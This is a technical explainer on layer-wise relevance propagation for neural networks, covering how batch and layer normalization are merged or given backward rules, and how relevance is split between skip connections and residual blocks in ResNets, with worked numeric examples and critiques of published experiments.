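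The merge is valid only in evaluation mode, when the normalization uses its stored statistics. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.fusion* contains a function that merges a convolution with the normalization after it. The function raises an error if either layer is in training mode or the normalization has no stored mean and variance. It returns a new convolution and leaves the original unchanged.

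Zennit, a Python library that implements LRP for PyTorch, changes the network temporarily. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) gives an example for a VGG-16 with batch normalization, in which the user creates a merging tool called SequentialMergeBatchNorm and passes it to the composite. The tool merges the layers before the composite assigns its rules. According to Zennit's reference pages, it keeps the normalization layer but resets its parameters so that the layer returns its input unchanged. This is another reason to use evaluation mode, since in training mode the layer would again normalize by the current batch's statistics.

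To find layers to merge, SequentialMergeBatchNorm lists the network's modules in the order the programmer registered them and looks for a batch normalization directly after a linear layer. Data may flow through the modules in a different order, in which case SequentialMergeBatchNorm can miss a pair or merge layers that are not neighbours.

The tool can also miss an activation function. PyTorch lets programmers apply a ReLU either as a registered module or as a plain function call, and only registered modules appear in the list. If a network applies a convolution, then a ReLU as a function call, then normalization, the convolution and normalization are adjacent in the list, so the tool incorrectly merges them despite the ReLU in between.

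For the neuron from earlier in this section, this mistake does not change the output at $a = (1, 1)$. The weighted sum is 2, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the normalization gives 0.5. The wrongly merged layer also gives 0.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. At $a = (0, 2)$ the outputs differ. The weighted sum is −2, the ReLU makes it 0, and the normalization gives −0.5, but the wrongly merged layer gives −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

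Zennit's second tool, NamedMergeBatchNorm, takes a list of which linear layers belong to which normalization, so the order of registration no longer matters, but the user has to get the list right. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* also describes ready-made canonizers for common networks, including one for torchvision's VGG networks and another for its ResNets. The ResNet canonizer also turns the skip connections into explicit sum modules.

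Undoing the merge restores the original parameters. If the user passes the merging tool to a composite, Zennit undoes the merge automatically when the composite is removed. Until then the model holds the merged weights, and the documentation warns against saving its parameters in that state.

Anyone who merges layers should check that the outputs still match those of the original layers. The tutorial *fusing batchnorm and conv* does this for the first convolution and normalization of a ResNet-18. It runs 16 random images through the original pair and the merged layer, then divides the size of the difference by the size of the output. The same test works for a whole network. For comparison, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) modifies vision transformers so that LRP can explain them, and reports that the modified models' raw scores differ from the originals' by less than $10^{-6}$.

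Comparing raw scores is better than comparing predicted classes, because a faulty merge can shift the scores without changing the predicted class. The example above shows why one input is not enough. Small errors in the formula can also go unnoticed. Guillemot and colleagues write the scale without the constant $\epsilon$ that batch normalization adds to the variance. This makes no visible difference for most channels, but if a channel's variance is close to $\epsilon$, the scale comes out about 1.4 times too large.

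Merging batch normalization preserves a network's outputs but does not guarantee a useful heatmap. Guillemot and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with normalization either before or after each linear layer. The networks reached 97.4% and 98.3% accuracy, but their heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image whether or not the normalization had been merged. A similar network without batch normalization gave sensible heatmaps. The researchers suggest the cause may be that the digits always appear in the same place, but they judged the heatmaps by eye and report no test of this explanation.

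### Normalization that depends on the input

Merging works because $s$, $\mu$ and $\beta$ are the same for every image. Fixed weights and bias cannot replace normalization layers that compute their statistics from the current input, even at test time.

Local response normalization, found in some early convolutional networks, divides each activation by a term that grows with its neighbours:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\big(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\big)^c},$$

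where $b$ and $c$ are constants and the sum includes $x_k$ itself. With $b = c = 1$ and two neurons, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) give outputs of 0, 1/3 and 2/9 for each neuron. The output rises and then falls, so the layer is not an affine function.

The simplest treatment regards the denominator as a constant and sends all the relevance of $y_k$ to $x_k$. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, proposed a rule that also gives relevance to the neighbours that suppressed $x_k$. It compares the actual input with one where only neuron $k$ is active, and uses the slope of the function at the actual input to estimate how much each neighbour contributed to the difference. The slope at the other point would not help, because there the derivative with respect to every neighbour is zero. The result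 is

$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1+b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{x_k x_j^2}{\big(1+b\sum_i x_i^2\big)^{c+1}}.$$

The first term belongs to $x_k$, and each term of the sum belongs to one neighbour. At (1, 1), again with $b = c = 1$, the terms are 0.5 and −0.22. They add up to 0.28, while the true output is 0.33. Dividing each term by 0.28 gives shares of 1.8 for the neuron itself and −0.8 for its neighbour.

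Binder and colleagues compared the two treatments by replacing pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measuring the area under the curve of the falling score, where lower is better. On 5,000 small images from CIFAR-10, their rule reduced the area from 37.1 to 35.5 when the other layers used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01, and from 56.1 to 53.8 when they used alpha-2 beta-1. On larger images from ImageNet and MIT Places, the gains were large for ε = 0.01 and ε = 1. But with ε = 100 their rule did worse than the simple treatment, and with z-plus or alpha-2 beta-1 the two differed by at most 2 points. The more complex rule therefore helps mainly alongside an epsilon rule with a small stabilizer.

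Layer normalization, which most transformers use, subtracts the mean $m$ of the input's own activations and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}},$$

where $v$ is their variance. RMSNorm, a common variant in language models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. A learned scale and shift may follow, but these are fixed and cause no difficulty.

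*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that multiplying the gradient by the input, which is equivalent to LRP-0 in a ReLU network, destroys nearly all the relevance in layer normalization. Only a fraction $\epsilon/(v+\epsilon)$ of the total gets through the layer, where $v$ is the variance of the activations. With $v = 1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, this is about one part in a million. This happens because doubling all the activations leaves the output almost unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero.

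Their remedy is to compute the denominator in the forward pass and treat it as a constant in the backward pass. In code, this takes one call that stops the gradient from flowing through the denominator. LRP-0 can handle the remaining operation, subtracting the mean, because it is linear. For activations (3, 1), the first output before division is 1, made up of 1.5 from the first input and −0.5 from the second, and relevance divides in the same proportions. Freezing the denominator is not canonization, because it makes the layer linear only for this one input, and another input has a different denominator.

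*AttnLRP* (2024) gives a second justification. It expands the division as a Taylor series around zero and obtains a rule that passes relevance through unchanged, as freezing the denominator does.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely kept this treatment. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) holds the standard deviation constant to explain predictions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3. *RelP* (2025) uses the same rule to find which components of a language model produce a given behaviour. For vision transformers, *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two methods that hold the attention weights and normalization statistics fixed.

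*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) simplifies further by passing relevance unchanged through the whole normalization layer, assuming that the layer only changes the scale of the activations. This is true of RMSNorm. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which turns (3, 1) in the example into values of opposite sign, so the assumption is only approximate for that layer.

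Omitting the rule for a single layer can ruin an explanation without any error message. Nishankar and colleagues found this when they applied AttnLRP to five vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages, using plain gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. The relevance reaching the input summed to zero in four of the models and to three times the score in the fifth. The heatmaps still looked reasonable, and their highest pixel fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images, so a localization test would not have caught the fault.

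Their own method freezes the denominator in every normalization layer. Changing the general class in the timm model library does not change every variant of these layers, so the program checks each one and stops if any lacks the rule. With this rule, the relevance at the input summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 times the score. The sum falls short of the score mostly because of the gamma rule in the convolutional layers near the input.

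Their approach still fails for MobileViT-v2, which normalizes over all positions and channels of a feature map at once. Subtracting a mean over the whole image makes every position depend on every other, so a rule that conserves relevance has to spread it across all positions. Treating this mean as a constant as well made the heatmaps locate objects less accurately and did not improve conservation, so Nishankar and colleagues left the model out of their conservation results.

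## Sending relevance through batch normalization without merging

Some LRP programs leave the network as it is and give the batch normalization layer its own backward rule. They can pass the relevance on unchanged (pass-through), multiply it by the layer's slope as an ordinary gradient would, or apply the epsilon rule as if each unit were a neuron with one input. Hui and Binder (2019) proposed another rule designed for batch normalization. How closely any of these rules matches merging depends mostly on the rule used in the neighbouring convolution. The comparisons with merging in the next four subsections are derived from the LRP formulas, not from experiments.

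### One neuron, several treatments

The neuron in the earlier example has activations (1, 1), weights (3, −1) and no bias, and is followed by a normalization with $s = 0.5$, $\mu = 4$ and $\beta = 1.5$. The intercept of the normalization is $d = \beta - s\mu = -0.5$. The weighted sum is $z = 2$ and the output is $y = sz + d = 0.5$. The neuron's relevance $R$ is also 0.5.

Pass-through assigns all of the relevance, 0.5, to $z$. The plain gradient multiplies the relevance by $s$, so $z$ receives 0.25. LRP-0 assigns relevance in proportion to each term's contribution to the output of 0.5. Since $z$ contributed $sz = 1$ and the intercept contributed −0.5, they receive 1 and −0.5. The convolution then divides the relevance of $z$ between its two inputs.

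| Treatment of the normalization | Relevance of $z$ | Inputs, LRP-0 in the convolution | Inputs, z-plus in the convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.5 | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 | 0.375, −0.125 | 0.25, 0 |
| LRP-0 | 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Merging | none | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

The plain gradient doesn't match merging in either column, and its results depend on the arbitrary scale of the convolution's weights. Suppose training had made those weights ten times larger. The stored mean and standard deviation would also be ten times larger, $s$ would be a tenth of its value, and the output would stay the same. Merging and pass-through would give the same relevance as before, but the plain gradient would give a tenth of its previous relevance.

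Zennit uses the plain gradient at any layer that has no rule, so people can end up with it without choosing it. Pass-through requires assigning a rule called Pass. Pahde and colleagues ran their experiments in Zennit with composites that have no rule for batch normalization, so they were probably comparing merged networks with the plain gradient, not with pass-through.

### With LRP-0 in the convolution

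When both layers use LRP-0, merging changes nothing, as shown earlier. The same cancellation works when the normalization uses the epsilon rule and the convolution uses LRP-0. For a positive output, input $j$ receives

$$R_j = \frac{a_j w_j}{z}\cdot\frac{s z}{y+\epsilon}\,R = \frac{a_j\,(s w_j)}{y+\epsilon}\,R .$$

This is the epsilon rule on the merged layer, so the two agree exactly for any ε. With ε = 0.1, both give 1.25 and −0.42. If the convolution also uses the epsilon rule, its stabilizer adds a small difference, which disappears as ε goes to 0.

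This equivalence is useful in innsight, an R package for explaining neural networks. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) introduced the package. According to its source file, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, batch normalization layers use LRP-0 by default, so a user who keeps all the defaults gets the heatmap of the merged network without merging any layers.

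Pass-through leaves out the factor $sz/y = 1 - d/y$, which is 2 for the example neuron. The omission can change the relative relevance of inputs, because the factor differs from neuron to neuron and each input sums relevance from many neurons. The shares that inputs receive from any single neuron keep their proportions.

We add a second neuron that takes the same inputs with weights (0, 2), followed by a normalization with $s = 0.5$, $\mu = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Its weighted sum is 2, and its output after normalization is also 2. We define the score as the first neuron's output plus half the second's, which is 1.5. LRP-0 assigns relevance 0.5 to the first neuron and 1 to the second.

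| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Merging | 1.5 | 0 |

The score is $(1.5a_1 - 0.5a_2 - 0.5) + (0.5a_2 + 0.5) = 1.5a_1$. The second input does not affect the score as long as both neurons stay active, yet pass-through gives that input half the relevance.

Pass-through can also reverse signs. Suppose the two contributions to a convolution are 1 and −2, so $z = -1$, and the normalization has $s = 0.5$, $\mu = -2$ and $\beta = 0$. The output is 0.5, which is positive because −1 is above the mean of −2. With a relevance of 0.5, merging assigns 0.5 to the first input, −1 to the second and 1 to the bias. Pass-through followed by LRP-0 assigns −0.5 to the first input and 1 to the second, so the input that lowered the output appears to support it. This reversal happens whenever $sz$ is negative but the intercept makes the output positive.

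Pass-through is exact for methods that explain a difference from a reference input, as DeepLIFT does. If the reference gives $z_0$ and $y_0$, then $y - y_0 = s(z - z_0)$. The intercept cancels, so the change in $z$ accounts for the whole change in $y$. Koenen and Wright describe this cancellation as a general property of DeepLIFT. LRP measures contributions from zero, so the intercept remains and a rule must account for it.

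*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) splits the activations of a network that combines several sensors into one part per sensor and one part for the biases. At a batch normalization layer, the method scales every part but adds the constant only to the bias part. If the example neuron's two inputs came from different sensors, the parts would be 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the same values that merging with LRP-0 gives.

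LRP-0 agrees with merging, but in a ReLU network it still gives the product of gradient and input, which is noisy in deep networks. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* averaged this product over neighbouring pixels to reduce the noise. This clearly improved localization for a VGG-11 without batch normalization but not for a ResNet-18, and the paper names batch normalization as the likely reason. The contributions in a region add up to the model's local output only if the biases are small. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch normalization.

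### With z-plus in the convolution

The usual composites use z-plus in the convolutions, and there pass-through does much better. On the merged layer, z-plus gives

$$R_j = \frac{(a_j s w_j)^+}{\sum_l (a_l s w_l)^+ + (b')^+}\,R ,$$

where $b'$ is the merged bias. Suppose $s$ is positive. If $b'$ is zero or negative, or if the program leaves biases out of the denominator, $s$ cancels and the result is z-plus on the original convolution with pass-through. The gamma and alpha-beta rules also agree with pass-through when $s$ is positive and no bias enters the denominator. For a positive scale, then, merging changes these explanations only through the bias.

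A positive bias takes relevance away from the inputs. In the earlier variant of the example neuron with $\mu = 1$, the merged bias absorbs 40% of the relevance, while pass-through gives all the relevance to the first input.

With a negative scale, as in the earlier variant with $s = -0.5$, merging moves the relevance from the first input to the second, while pass-through leaves it on the first. If the neuron's relevance is still 0.5 and the bias stays in the denominator, the second input receives only 0.06 because the merged bias of 3.5 absorbs the rest.

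Combining LRP-0 on the normalization with z-plus in the convolution gives worse results than pass-through. In the first table, this combination assigns the inputs a total of 1, twice what merging assigns. If the factor were 2 in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16, the total would grow by a factor of 8,192. Dividing the heatmap by its maximum would hide this growth but not the differences between neurons. The combination can also reverse signs, as in the neuron with contributions 1 and −2, where LRP-0 gives $z$ a relevance of −0.5 and z-plus passes this to the first input, even though that input raised the output.

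Users can easily set up this combination by accident. In innsight, a user can assign a rule to each layer type, and any type without an assigned rule gets LRP-0. Someone who chooses the alpha-beta rule for convolutions but no rule for batch normalization will therefore mix alpha-beta with LRP-0. The package's "pass" option for normalization layers avoids this.

The alpha-2 beta-1 rule fails when applied to the normalization layer itself because it normalizes positive and negative contributions separately. In the example neuron, $z$ is the only positive contribution and the intercept is the only negative one, so $z$ gets twice the incoming relevance no matter how small the intercept is.

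### Normalization before the linear layer

When the normalization comes first, pass-through differs from merging even with positive scales and no bias, because each input has its own scale and mean, which change the proportions between inputs.

In the earlier example, inputs (1, 3) became −1 and 2 after normalization, and the linear layer summed them to 1. If the output's relevance is 1, LRP-0 with pass-through gives the inputs −1 and 2. Merging gives them 0.5 and 3, and gives the bias −2.5. Applying LRP-0 to the normalization as well reproduces the merged result, since it multiplies −1 by $0.5/(-1)$ and 2 by $3/2$. Pass-through and merging also differ under z-plus, as the earlier example showed.

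Programs that merge batch normalization into the convolution and then reset the old normalization layer also use pass-through, sending relevance through the reset layer unchanged. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022) describes this procedure for networks that detect generated images. The reset layer returns its input exactly, so pass-through causes no error in this case.

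### Merging and pass-through compared by eye

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with pass-through, a method earlier LRP work had used for normalization layers. They applied the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and, at the input, a rule that accounts for the allowed range of pixel values. They treated a positive bias as an extra neuron that receives its own share of the relevance.

On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the two treatments gave nearly the same heatmaps for a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalization. Merging slightly reduced the relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. Both treatments highlighted the edges of the digits, while heatmaps for the network trained without batch normalization highlighted whole strokes. That difference comes from training a different network. On the fully connected networks described earlier, neither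 treatment gave a usable heatmap.

The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The network had seven convolutional layers, each directly followed by batch normalization, and reached 93.78% accuracy. Pass-through worked well when the background was uniform and very different in colour from the object. When the colours were similar, the object's shape was still visible but stood out less. On varied backgrounds, such as those in the pictures of a frog, a horse and a deer, pass-through gave poor heatmaps. Merging gave better contrast in all these cases, although its heatmaps were also weaker for varied backgrounds than for uniform ones.

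In a longer version of the paper, Guillemot and colleagues added ImageNet pictures and a VGG-16 with batch normalization. In pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds, pass-through marked many background pixels, while merging marked almost none. In cluttered scenes, both highlighted the target, such as a tape player or a saxophone, but pass-through also highlighted other things.

In the CIFAR-10 network and the VGG-16, the normalization follows the convolution, so a positive scale cancels under these rules. Only positive merged biases and negative scales can change the heatmap, so these improvements must come from one or both of them. Positive biases could plausibly improve the contrast. If the merged bias is 1, a neuron that receives positive contributions of 1.5 from an object passes on 60% of its relevance, while a neuron that receives 0.25 from a flat patch of sky passes on only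 20%. The biases would then absorb a larger share of the relevance in the background, and the object would stand out more. Guillemot and colleagues did not examine this. One could test it by leaving the biases out of the denominators in the merged network, since any remaining difference from pass-through must then come from negative scales.

Whether more contrast makes a heatmap a better explanation depends on which parts of the image the network uses. Guillemot and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye, expecting a good one to mark the object and leave the background white. If a network recognizes ships partly by the water, such a heatmap would be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that relevance largely coincides with the foreground object in MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is why they added ImageNet, and they call for a numerical measure. Their evidence favours merging in convolutional networks,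 but it consists of a small set of example images.

### A dedicated rule

Hui and Binder kept the normalization layer instead of merging it. According to Guillemot and colleagues, Hui and Binder analysed MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet with different LRP rules and then proposed a new rule for batch normalization. Several published rules that seem natural choices performed poorly on widely used networks. Hui and Binder attribute this to assumptions in the rules that do not hold for particular networks. Their own rule scored better in their quantitative tests and worked across common architectures.

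As part of their case, they used the epsilon rule on the normalization layers to detect artifacts of training in MobileNet and artifacts of layer design in ResNet. One observation from the LRP analysis led them to modify a ResNet so that it converged faster early in training. Someone looking for such faults has a reason to keep the original network, because the normalization layer may itself be the problem. But where the neighbouring convolution uses LRP-0, the epsilon rule on the normalization gives the same relevance as merging, so a merged network explained with signed rules would show the same faults in its heatmaps.

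A dedicated rule also avoids having to find the right neighbouring layer to merge with, and it works on an unmodified DenseNet. However, someone has to design and justify the rule, and the explanation still depends on how the network is implemented, a dependence that merging removes.

A rule applied only at the normalization layer cannot reproduce merging in every case. When the normalization follows the convolution, such a rule passes back one number per unit, the relevance of $z$, which the convolution then distributes among its inputs. If the scale is negative and the convolution uses z-plus, the convolution assigns relevance only to inputs that raise $z$, but those inputs lower the output. Changing the number cannot move relevance to the inputs that raise the output. With a positive bias, the correct number depends on the sum of the positive contributions, but the normalization layer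 receives only the net sum $z$.

How much this matters for a network depends on how many of its channels have negative scales or positive merged biases, which anyone can count from the stored parameters. The published comparisons do not show which approach gives better heatmaps. Guillemot and colleagues knew of Hui and Binder's rule but compared merging only with pass-through. Pahde and colleagues cite the rule as evidence that batch normalization causes problems for LRP, but did not include it in their experiments.

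## ResNets: splitting relevance between the skip connection and the residual block

With batch normalization merged into the convolutions, the addition is the only operation in each ResNet block that still lacks an LRP rule. It sums the output of the block's layers, $F(x)$, and the value $x$ from the skip connection, so the backward pass has to divide each sum's relevance between the two. Published methods do this in several ways, and can even assign opposite signs to the same branch's relevance.

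### Turning the addition into a layer

In torchvision's ResNet code, the addition is one line inside the function that runs a block. Zennit can attach rules only to registered modules, so its ResNet canonizer adds a module called Sum to each block and rewrites the function to use it. The built-in LRP composites then apply a rule called Norm to this module. Norm is Zennit's version of the epsilon rule for layers without weights.

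Alexander Binder, one of the inventors of LRP, made the same change by hand in *copy_resnet_wrap_poolnconv_v6.py*. Its blocks stack the two branches into one tensor and pass it to a summing layer, which uses the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. A helper file, *lrp_general6.py*, looks up the rule for each type of layer and stops with an error if the user's list has no rule for the summing layer.

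Relevance multiplies in a ResNet if the residual additions aren't explicit layers. Zennit runs LRP inside PyTorch's gradient computation, so its backward pass carries relevance instead of gradients. Where no rule applies, it uses the plain gradient, as with batch normalization. The derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1, so an addition without a rule sends its full relevance into both branches. If the layers inside the block conserve relevance, the two copies add up at $x$ to twice the original amount, and the next block doubles the total again. Binder's code lists 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks for the four stages of ResNet-50, or 16 altogether, so the total relevance can reach $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ times the output score. In ResNet-18, with 8 blocks, it can reach 256 times the score.

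Copying the full relevance to both branches at each addition is an easy error to miss because it does not change how the heatmap looks. For a given image, each LRP rule multiplies the incoming relevance by fixed numbers, and every path from the output to the pixels crosses all 16 additions. The result is therefore the same heatmap as sending half to each branch, multiplied by 2^16 = 65,536. Dividing by the maximum before plotting removes this factor, but comparing the total relevance at the input with the score would reveal the error.

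A Sum module splits relevance only if the composite assigns it a rule. The code in *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a discussion on Zennit's issue page, does not assign one. It applies the ResNet canonizer but assigns rules by name, from a list of convolutions, average pooling and linear layers collected before the canonizer ran. The list therefore omits the Sum modules, and the additions would still copy relevance. The user who posted the code was investigating heatmaps in which a few spots held nearly all the relevance. The copying cannot explain those heatmaps, because it scales every pixel by the same factor.

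A program needs no special rule for the addition if it carries the ratio $c = R/a$ of relevance to activation and multiplies by the activation only at the end. It can copy $c$ into both branches, which then receive relevance $x\,c$ and $F(x)\,c$, and these add up to $y\,c = R$. Computing the gradient times the input works this way. The transformer method of Ali and colleagues freezes the denominators of layer normalization and then takes this product, so it splits relevance at the residual sums without extra code. If a program instead copied relevance itself into both branches, the total could double at each addition. In a transformer language model with 32 layers and two additions per layer, it could grow by a factor of $2^{64}$, or about $10^{19}$.

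Two other tools avoid the problem. The *Developer Documentation* for RelevancePropagation.jl, a Julia package for LRP, describes composites that keep a separate set of rules for the layers inside each skip connection. DynamicLRP works on the computation graph, where an addition appears whether or not the programmer registered it as a module.

### Ways to split one sum

Let $x$ be the value from the skip connection at one neuron, $F$ the block's output at the same neuron, and $R$ the relevance of their sum. The epsilon rule with a tiny stabilizer splits relevance by the signed ratio:

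$$R_{\text{skip}} = \frac{x}{x+F}\,R, \qquad R_{\text{block}} = \frac{F}{x+F}\,R .$$

Otsuki and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, proposed splitting relevance where the two branches meet and compared several ways to do it. One uses absolute values:

$$R_{\text{skip}} = \frac{|x|}{|x|+|F|}\,R, \qquad R_{\text{block}} = \frac{|F|}{|x|+|F|}\,R .$$

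One option gives each branch $R/2$. Another ignores identity skips, which carry $x$ unchanged, and sends all the relevance through the residual block. One could also apply the z-plus rule to the sum of the two branches.

The table gives the relevance of the skip connection first and that of the block second. In every column, the skip value is 3 and the sum's relevance is 1.

| Split | Block output −2 | Block output 0 | Block output −2.9 |
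|---|---|---|---|
| Signed ratio | 3, −2 | 1, 0 | 30, −29 |
| Absolute ratio | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| Equal split | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Ignoring identity skips | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| z-plus | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

All five conserve relevance, since every pair adds up to 1. Only the signed ratio shows that the block lowered the output from 3 to 1. It is also the only one consistent with using LRP-0 in the other layers, so combining the two in a ReLU network gives the gradient times the input, whatever its skip connections look like. But it produces large positive and negative relevances that nearly cancel.

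Because the absolute ratio ignores sign, it never gives a branch more relevance than the sum had, but it also gives 0.4 to the block that lowered the output, as if the block had raised it. The z-plus rule gives that block zero. This avoids assigning positive relevance to a branch that lowered the output, but a block that removed most of the signal then receives the same relevance as one that did nothing.

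An equal split ignores the size and sign of the terms. A block that outputs zero still receives half the relevance, and so does a skip connection that carries zero. In a network of 16 blocks, only $1/65{,}536$ of the relevance would pass through all 16 skip connections, even if most blocks barely changed their input.

Ignoring identity skips has the most drastic effect. In the first column, the block receives all the relevance for an output that it reduced by two thirds. Ignoring the skips also forces relevance through every layer, even though activations can bypass layers through the skip connections.

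### When the sum is close to zero

The signed ratio has no upper limit. With a skip value of 3 and a block output of −2.99, the two shares are 300 and −299 times the sum's relevance. If the block output is −2.999, they are 3,000 and −2,999 times. The stabilizer of $10^{-6}$ has little effect until the sum is about that small.

In a ResNet, when the skip connection and the residual block add up to a small value, the sum usually has little relevance to split between them. The sum passes through a ReLU before reaching the next layers, and the usual rules give a neuron relevance in proportion to its activation. If the branches contribute 3 and −2.999 and relevance equals activation, the sum has a relevance of 0.001. The branches then receive relevances of 3 and −2.999, the same as their values.

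The heatmap can also jump after a tiny change in the image. If the block output falls slightly further, to −3.001, the sum turns negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and both branches receive no relevance. The skip connection's relevance moves from 3 to 0 and the block's from about −3 to 0. The total hardly changes, but the two amounts can land on different pixels. A contributor to the PyTorch forum thread *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in PyTorch* warned that LRP without constraints has "continuity issues" at residual connections, and may have meant this jump.

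The absolute ratio avoids the jump. When the sum is 0.001, it gives each branch a relevance of about 0.0005, which falls smoothly to zero as the ReLU switches off. This is a better reason to use the absolute ratio than conservation, since the signed ratio also conserves relevance.

### Blocks with negative outputs

The last convolution of a residual block has no ReLU after it, so $F$ is often negative. The other LRP rules assume that a neuron with relevance had a positive output, and they fail in different ways when it did not.

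Suppose the block output of −2 comes from two inputs to its last convolution, which contribute 1 and −3 respectively. The signed ratio gives the block a relevance of −2. If the convolution uses LRP-0, the inputs receive 1 and −3, which is correct because the first raised the sum of the skip connection and the block, and the second lowered it. If it uses the z-plus rule, the first input receives the whole −2, which has the wrong sign, and the second receives 0, because only the first has a positive contribution. The alpha-2 beta-1 rule gives −4 and 2, with both signs wrong.

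Zennit's EpsilonPlus composite and the settings in Binder's ResNet code both use this combination of the signed ratio at the Sum modules and z-plus in the convolutions. The absolute ratio works better with z-plus here because it gives the block a relevance of 0.4, which z-plus passes to the first input, the one that did raise the sum.

With the gamma rule, relevance can explode. The two contributions in the example become $1+\gamma$ and $-3$, and the rule divides each by their sum, $\gamma - 2$. At $\gamma = 1.9$, the inputs receive $-29$ and $30$ times the block's relevance. At $\gamma = 2$, the sum is zero and the division is undefined. A ReLU right after the convolution would prevent this, because a neuron with a negative sum would have no relevance to pass on.

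A participant in the Zennit discussion identified this mechanism. The project's maintainer had seen the same instability in other LRP programs that combined the gamma rule with ResNet canonization. The maintainer then printed the total relevance and its range after every layer of a ResNet-18. The default $\gamma = 0.25$ broke down, while $\gamma = 4$ worked better. The example suggests that this is because the denominator vanishes at $\gamma = N/P - 1$, where $P$ is the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and $-N$ the sum of its negative ones. With $\gamma = 0.25$ this happens when $N = 1.25P$, but with $\gamma = 4$ only when $N = 5P$, which should be rarer.

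A large $\gamma$ does not fix the signs, however. In the example, $\gamma = 4$ assigns the two inputs relevances of −5 and 3, both with the wrong sign, much as the z-plus rule does. The participant suggested favouring negative contributions when the neuron's output is negative. With $\gamma = 2$, the contributions would become 1 and −9, and a block relevance of −2 would split into 0.25 and −2.25, which have the right signs. The denominator would also move away from zero instead of towards it. In the participant's small test, the total relevance at the input stayed bounded and the heatmaps looked sensible. Zennit's current gamma rule is a generalized form that also accepts negative inputs.

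In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), Nyiri and Gibaru also report that the standard rules worked badly on ResNet-50. The epsilon rule overflowed unless ε was greater than 1, which was too large to give useful results, and the gamma rule gave very poor images. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026), Binder varied the LRP settings for ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-T. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, faithfulness fell when $\gamma$ was too low or when beta, the weight of negative contributions, was too high. The $\gamma$ result fits the Zennit maintainer's observation, but it also holds for networks without ResNet's ReLU after the sum, so the mechanism above is probably only part of the cause.

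### What the comparison on ResNet-50 found

Otsuki and colleagues tested their splits on ResNet-50 with images from ImageNet and a dataset of bird species. Their main measure was the insertion-deletion score, which is the area under the model's confidence curve during insertion minus the area during deletion. Insertion adds pixels to an uninformative image, starting with the most relevant. Deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order. A good heatmap makes confidence rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion, which gives a high score.

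On ImageNet, their method scored 54.5. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional feature maps, scored 37.1. Their LRP baseline scored 1.1, about what a random order of pixels would get. Adding and removing pixels in random order gives nearly the same area if both use the same filler.

These numbers suggest that relevance splitting makes LRP work on ResNets, but the ablations, which give the same score as a fraction, make this less clear.

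| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal split, identity skips ignored | 0.510 |
| Equal split, identity skips included | 0.517 |
| Absolute ratio, identity skips ignored | 0.510 |
| Absolute ratio, identity skips included | 0.545 |

Ignoring every identity skip still gave 0.510, compared with 0.011 for the baseline, so most of the improvement cannot come from dividing relevance at those skips. Including the skips added 0.007 with the equal split and 0.035 with the absolute ratio, which was the best of the four.

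Quantizing the heatmap after LRP had a larger effect. Otsuki and colleagues replace the heatmap's continuous values with a limited number of levels, and in a separate ablation this step alone raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. That ablation probably used one of the variants that ignore identity skips, since they also score 0.510. Without quantization, the score was almost the same as Grad-CAM's 0.371.

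It is odd that rounding helps so much. The insertion-deletion score depends on the order of the pixels, and rounding can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two pixels. The gain would have to come from how the program orders tied pixels, for example if it adds them in connected strips instead of scattered dots. A network may recognize an object sooner from connected patches, but that is little evidence of which pixels it used. Comparing all the methods with and without the same rounding would show how much of the advantage over Grad-CAM comes from the splitting rule.

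The experiments also used pass-through for batch normalization. This rule ignores the merged biases and the signs of the scales, so the ranking of the splits might change in a network whose normalization layers have been merged.

Otsuki and colleagues emphasize that their method conserves relevance. Checking conservation helps catch errors such as copying relevance to both branches at the additions, but it doesn't determine which split to choose. All four variants in the table conserve relevance at the sums, including the two that ignore identity skips, and the signed ratio would too. A rule that always sent all the relevance to the skip connection would also conserve it, but would leave the residual blocks out of the explanation.

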